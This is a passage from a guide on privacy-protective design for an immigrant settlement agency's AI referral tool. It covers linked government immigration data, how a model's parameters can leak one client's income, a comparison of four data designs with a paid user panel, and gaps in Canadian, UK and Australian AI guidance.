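The database covers immigrants admitted since 1952 and people with temporary permits since 1980, along with tax records since 1982. It can also provide income figures for asylum claimants, who are mostly missing from the federal settlement data. Researchers with approved projects can link it to hospital, education and census records. In November 2025 Statistics Canada eased its limits on linking several files at once, according to the University of Toronto (2025). This makes the data more useful but people easier to identify.

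Statistics Canada assessed the privacy risks itself and concluded that the chance of accidental disclosure was extremely low. This seems plausible, since a user would have to get past several safeguards. But only the check on projects deals directly with group harm. Staff who vet a table for small counts would have no reason to stop a result that made landlords avoid all Tigrinya speakers. British Columbia's secure environment goes a little further by accepting only projects with a clear public benefit, to limit harm to communities as well as individuals, and by requiring anti-racism training for researchers who use the survey.

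Secure access can also conflict with community control. A university researcher can apply to study Eritrean refugees' incomes, while a small Eritrean association may have nobody who qualifies for access. The association could pay Statistics Canada for a custom table, but it could not check the researcher's findings against the records.

### When the output is a trained model

These rules work best for tables, which staff can read before release. A trained model is harder to check because its parameters, the numbers it learned during training, can contain information about individuals.

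Even a very simple model can reveal someone's income. Only one of the six Tigrinya speakers in the invented agency's small town is over 40. Suppose a model predicts yearly income with the formula

income = a + b × z

where z is 1 for Tigrinya speakers over 40 in that town and 0 for everyone else. Standard fitting sets a to the average income of everyone else, say $30,000. It then chooses b so that the prediction for the one remaining man matches his income exactly. If b is −11,400, anyone with the model can work out that he earns $18,600.

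Staff would probably spot this in a model with two parameters, but not in one with a million. A million parameters take up about 4 megabytes if each needs four bytes. The agency's whole intake file would take up 0.6 megabytes if it held 50 one-byte answers for each of 12,000 clients, so the model would have room for several copies of it. The model may not have memorised the file, but nobody could rule that out by reading the parameters.

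Statistics Canada's rounding rule covers tables and descriptive results, and it is unclear how staff would apply it to a large model. Even rounded to −11,000, b would reveal the man's income to within a few hundred dollars. Keeping the model inside the environment and releasing only its predictions would not protect him either, because a query about a Tigrinya speaker over 40 in that town would return the same $18,600.

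The facility has several partial solutions. It could allow only simple models in which every parameter depends on a minimum number of people. It could require differential privacy during training, though this reduces accuracy for small groups. It could also attack the model before release, for example by checking whether the model is more confident about people in its training data than about similar people outside it. A failed attack is useful evidence that the model is safe to release, but a better attack might succeed later, when it is too late to recall every copy.

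Testing a model is much easier to do safely than training one. A developer can send a finished model into the secure environment, where staff run it on real records and release only the number of people tested and the number of mistakes for each group. The model's parameters do not change during the test, so they can't store information about the clients. The developer could still hide a client's details in the results, so staff would have to limit and check the results before releasing them.

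However, Statistics Canada's database would be poorly suited to testing a referral tool. It shows where immigrants live and what they earn, but the tool uses intake answers about things like housing and mental health, and many of those answers never leave the agency that collects them.

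## A worked design for a referral tool

Suppose a developer offers to build the invented agency's referral tool and asks for the records of all 12,000 clients, including case notes. The agency should ask whether the tool needs client records at all before it negotiates over which fields to remove.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) similarly requires agencies to describe the problem without assuming a particular technology, compare AI with other options and begin with the simplest design.

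### A tool that searches a directory

The agency mainly has a search problem, because no settlement worker can remember every service in the region, when it opens and who may use it. A worker could choose a client's needs from a list, such as "English class", "evenings" and "childcare", then add the client's language and the part of the region where she lives. The software would filter a directory of services and show the matches. It might not need AI, though a language model could help if workers prefer to type the needs as a sentence.

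A model trained on past records could learn patterns missing from the directory, such as that clients who work nights tend to drop out of morning classes. But Tigrinya speakers have only 60 records, so they would probably gain the least from the training, although they are among the easiest clients to identify.

A better directory of services would help clients more than additional client records would. It should list the languages each service offers, who is eligible, how long the wait is and when someone last checked the entry. If a clinic is listed as "multilingual" but nobody there speaks Tigrinya, the tool will send Tigrinya speakers to the wrong place however many client records the developer has.

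Keeping the directory accurate takes staff time. If it lists 300 services and each takes ten minutes to check, a full round takes 50 hours. Four rounds a year would cost $7,000 at $35 an hour. The agency could share this work with neighbouring organisations, since the directory contains no client data.

The tool still handles personal information while it runs. If a worker types "Tigrinya, eviction" and the name of the small town into a website, the company that runs it learns almost enough to identify someone. The agency can avoid this by running the search on its own computers and leaving out names and client numbers. The tool doesn't need anyone's immigration status either, because it can show each service's eligibility rules and let the worker check them.

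### Four designs compared

The table compares a directory tool, tested by a paid panel, with three designs that use client records. The margins of error assume that the tool makes a bad suggestion for about 10 per cent of people.

| | Directory and paid panel | Synthetic records for the developer, real ones for testing | De-identified structured records under contract | Case notes for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
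| What the tool could learn | Nothing from client records; it relies on the directory and rules that staff write | Broad patterns, such as which needs often occur together | Past referral patterns, including workers' mistakes | The reasons behind referrals, along with personal stories |
| Precision for Tigrinya speakers | About ±11 points with 30 members | About ±8 points if all 60 agree, ±11 if half do | No better than testing inside the agency | No better, since longer records do not add people |
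| Precision for larger groups | Also ±11 points with 30 members each | Much better, if staff review enough cases | Much better, if staff review enough cases | Much better, if staff review enough cases |
| Who could be identified | Panel members, by staff and interpreters | Clients whose records the generator copies | Members of small groups, especially if town and age remain | Almost anyone in the notes, including relatives |
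| Consent or other legal basis | Each member's consent | Consent, since even synthetic records start from real ones | Consent that names the developer | Separate consent for the notes, which cannot cover other people in them |
| If an enforcement body asks | The agency has a short list of members until it deletes it | The agency has no new real data, if testing leaves no extra copy | The developer may have to hand over its copy | The developer may have to hand over accounts of how people entered the country |

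None of these designs can show how well the tool works for the six Tigrinya speakers in the small town. The agency should say this openly instead of reporting a result for six people.

### What the panel would do

A panel of 150 people could include 30 Tigrinya speakers, 30 people from each of three other small language groups, and 30 of the agency's remaining clients. Each member would bring a real or made-up need to a session with an interpreter. Two experienced workers would then judge separately whether the tool's suggestions suited that person.

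The panel can include people missing from the agency's records, such as those waiting for a decision on a refugee claim. The agency can invite them through other organisations without recording which panel members they are.

The prices here are invented but plausible. Paying each member $60 would cost $9,000, and interpreters at $80 a session would cost $12,000. If each worker spent 15 minutes on a case, their time would add about $2,600. The total is nearly $24,000, about half of it for interpreters. Cutting the interpreters would save the most money but exclude the people the agency most needs to hear from.

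A cheaper panel could test only Tigrinya and one other small language. It would cost under $10,000 with the same precision for each group, but the agency would learn nothing about its other small languages.

People who volunteer for the panel may be more confident than other clients, and someone who brings a made-up need may leave out the details that make her own situation difficult. Panel members also judge only whether a suggestion looks suitable, which is easier than judging whether it would lead to a job or a safer home.

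It also creates a new list of people by language, which an enforcement body could demand. Accounting rules may require the agency to keep payment records for years, so it should leave people's language out of them. It should delete the contact list soon after the last session.

### The three designs that use client records

Synthetic records would let the developer build and debug the software without seeing real clients' records. Staff could then test the finished tool on real records, on an office computer with no internet connection. A small non-profit could probably manage this modest version of a secure research environment.

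The test would still take a lot of staff time away from clients. If two workers each spent 15 minutes on each of 600 cases, including all 60 Tigrinya speakers, they would need 300 hours in total, which would cost about $10,500.

Synthetic data do not guarantee privacy or diversity, especially for small groups. Official guidance is rather optimistic about them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) describes synthetic data as a way of "ensuring privacy and diversity without compromising sensitive information".

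In the EU, the AI Act's new permission might let the agency test for bias without asking each client, but the agency should ask anyway. The European Disability Forum considers the change worrying, according to EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position*.

Sharing structured records would give the developer real referral patterns. Removing each person's town and using wide age bands would protect most of the 60 Tigrinya speakers, but would lose local detail. The contract would limit how the developer uses the records, and could also set a deletion date and require the developer to give warning of any legal demand for them when the law allows it. A developer abroad might also have to obey another government.

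Case notes are the most informative source but the hardest to anonymise without making them less useful. They also describe husbands, children and landlords who never consented to being in the dataset.

Training on notes would also give the agency more work. Under the Australian standard, an organisation that fine-tunes a supplier's model (trains it further on its own data) takes over the supplier's responsibility for applying the standard. The standard does not bind a Canadian non-profit, but an agency with no engineers would still become responsible for a model it could not inspect or repair.

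### Adding people without pooling records

The best argument for sharing records is that a single agency has too few Tigrinya speakers to test the tool well. If seven agencies each had 60, together they could test it on 420 people and reduce the margin of error to just under 3 points.

But the agencies could do this without pooling any records. Each agency could run the same test on its own computer and share only how many people it tested and how many mistakes it found. They would have to agree on what counts as a mistake and try not to count anyone twice.

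Pooling the records would also be slow. In the UK Government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026), one team reports that aligning privacy notices across departments took over a year before its AI analysis could begin. Seven non-profits with few lawyers might take at least as long. A combined file would also be more useful to an enforcement body than any one agency's records.

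### What official guidance leaves out

The UK guidelines include a checklist for confirming that a team knows what task the data will support, which uses are out of scope, who approves AI uses, and whether the data may be used for training or only for testing. They also recommend writing notes on how well a dataset represents people and carrying out an impact assessment that covers re-identification.

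However, the guidelines set no minimum group size. They mention consent but do not explain how to obtain it from people who depend on a service. Their acknowledgements include government bodies, consultancies and technology companies, but no organisation that represents service users.

Another item on the checklist is whether a team can reconstruct its training datasets exactly. Exact reconstruction helps an auditor find out why a model made a mistake, but it conflicts with deleting the record of a client who withdraws consent. A directory tool mostly avoids this conflict because the agency can keep every version of the directory without keeping a list of who searched it. Those versions show what the tool could have suggested on a given day.

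The Australian standard is more detailed. It directs agencies to keep out data the system does not need, while *Statement 19* directs them to retain sensitive attributes in test data to check for bias. Agencies can follow both rules by keeping the attribute in the test data and never giving it to the tool. Under the standard, agencies should also consider people defined by migration status when they identify who a project affects. But its design and data stages do not cover what to do when a group is too small to test.

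The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to test data and models for unintended bias before using them. It covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so it would not bind the agency.

The Directive's scope is also an awkward fit for this kind of tool. It covers a system that recommends options to an official making an administrative decision, but not a chatbot that directs a client to government websites. This makes sense for a rule about government decisions. But a newcomer with basic English who uses a chatbot alone may be at more risk from a bad suggestion than one whose worker can spot the mistake.

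The Government of Canada's *Guidance on Data Quality* (2024), which supports the Directive, lists nine dimensions of quality, including accuracy, completeness and timeliness, but not representativeness.

The federal impact questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, does cover it. Anyone can reuse the tool for free, and its 106 questions would give the agency a good list of topics to discuss. Questions about data account for up to 55 of the 169 risk points, more than any other area.

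The agency should not rely on the final score, though. Staff who don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, which can make a project look safer when the question is about risk. An agency that never checked how its tool affects different groups could therefore score better than one that checked and found a problem.

Consultation also has little effect on the risk score. A project can reduce that score by 15 per cent if it earns at least 60 of the 75 points for managing risks. Only ten of those points are for consultation, so a project could qualify for the reduction without any consultation.

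### What the agency should write down

A short record written before the test would make it harder for the agency to change its aims later unnoticed. Most of these headings come from the UK checklist or the Australian standard, and the entries are for the directory tool.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help settlement workers find suitable services for clients |
| Uses ruled out | Deciding who is eligible, ranking clients, looking for fraud, immigration enforcement |
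| Owner | The settlement services manager, who can switch the tool off |
| Fields refused | Name, client number, exact address, immigration status, health, safety at home, case notes |
| Known gaps | No reliable result for the small town or for untested languages; people who avoid the agency may be missing |
| Access | Two staff members can see panel answers; the developer sees only totals and general descriptions of mistakes |
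| Deletion | Contact details 30 days after the last session; individual answers by 31 December 2027 |
| Designs rejected | The three that use client records, with the reasons |
| Results that stop the project | Too many mistakes in two or more small language groups, or no improvement over the current directory |

The refused fields affect how workers use the tool. If a client says she is unsafe at home, her worker should arrange that referral without the tool, so that no search reveals it.

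"Too many mistakes" needs a number. The agency might choose six or more bad suggestions among the 30 people in a language group:

| True error rate for the group | Chance of six or more mistakes among 30 people |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 30% | 92% |

The rule would usually catch a tool that is wrong for 30 per cent of a group, but almost half the time it would miss one that is wrong for 20 per cent. A stricter limit would catch more bad tools but also reject more good ones.

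Testing several groups also makes a false alarm more likely. If the true error rate is 10 per cent in all four small language groups, there is about a 26 per cent chance that at least one will reach six mistakes, but only about a 3 per cent chance that two or more will. It therefore seems reasonable to pause the tool for one language if only that group reaches six mistakes, then fix the cause and test again, and to stop the whole project if two or more groups do.

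A single dangerous suggestion, such as sending someone in crisis to a service that has closed, should also pause the tool for everyone, even if the overall error rate is low.

The comparison with the current directory matters because even a harmless tool costs money. Workers could handle some made-up cases with the tool and similar ones with the directory. If the tool does not help them find suitable services faster or more often, the agency should stop the project.

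After launch, the agency needs a simple way to notice new problems. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints and cases where staff override a system. The agency could count, for each language, how often workers ignore the tool's suggestions, without recording client numbers. A high count for Tigrinya would be a reason to investigate, although workers may have ignored the suggestions because they knew of a better service.

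### The agency's decision

The directory tool with a panel seems the best choice. The full panel and directory checks would cost about $31,000 in the first year, plus the cost of the software. That is a lot for an organisation that may be laying off staff, and a searchable spreadsheet with accurate entries might provide much of the benefit.

The Canadian guide on departmental responsibilities advises departments not to invest in technology unless they have the capacity to understand, develop and maintain it. This is good advice for a non-profit too. The guide also suggests experimenting with free and low-cost tools, such as online generative AI, in proportion to the risk. A settlement agency could safely test these tools with made-up cases, but not with a client's story.

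A directory tool doesn't use data on what happened to past clients, which is a fair objection to it. If staff wrongly assume that Tigrinya speakers mostly need basic English, they may write that assumption into the rules, and nurses and teachers will keep getting the wrong suggestions. Using past records might not correct this, since the same staff made the earlier referrals. Panel members could point out the mistake directly.

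The agency could reconsider if the panel finds mistakes that better directory entries and rules cannot fix. It would then have a specific question to answer, such as whether clients who work nights finish evening courses. Staff could answer it using the attendance records of clients who consent, without sending the records to the developer.
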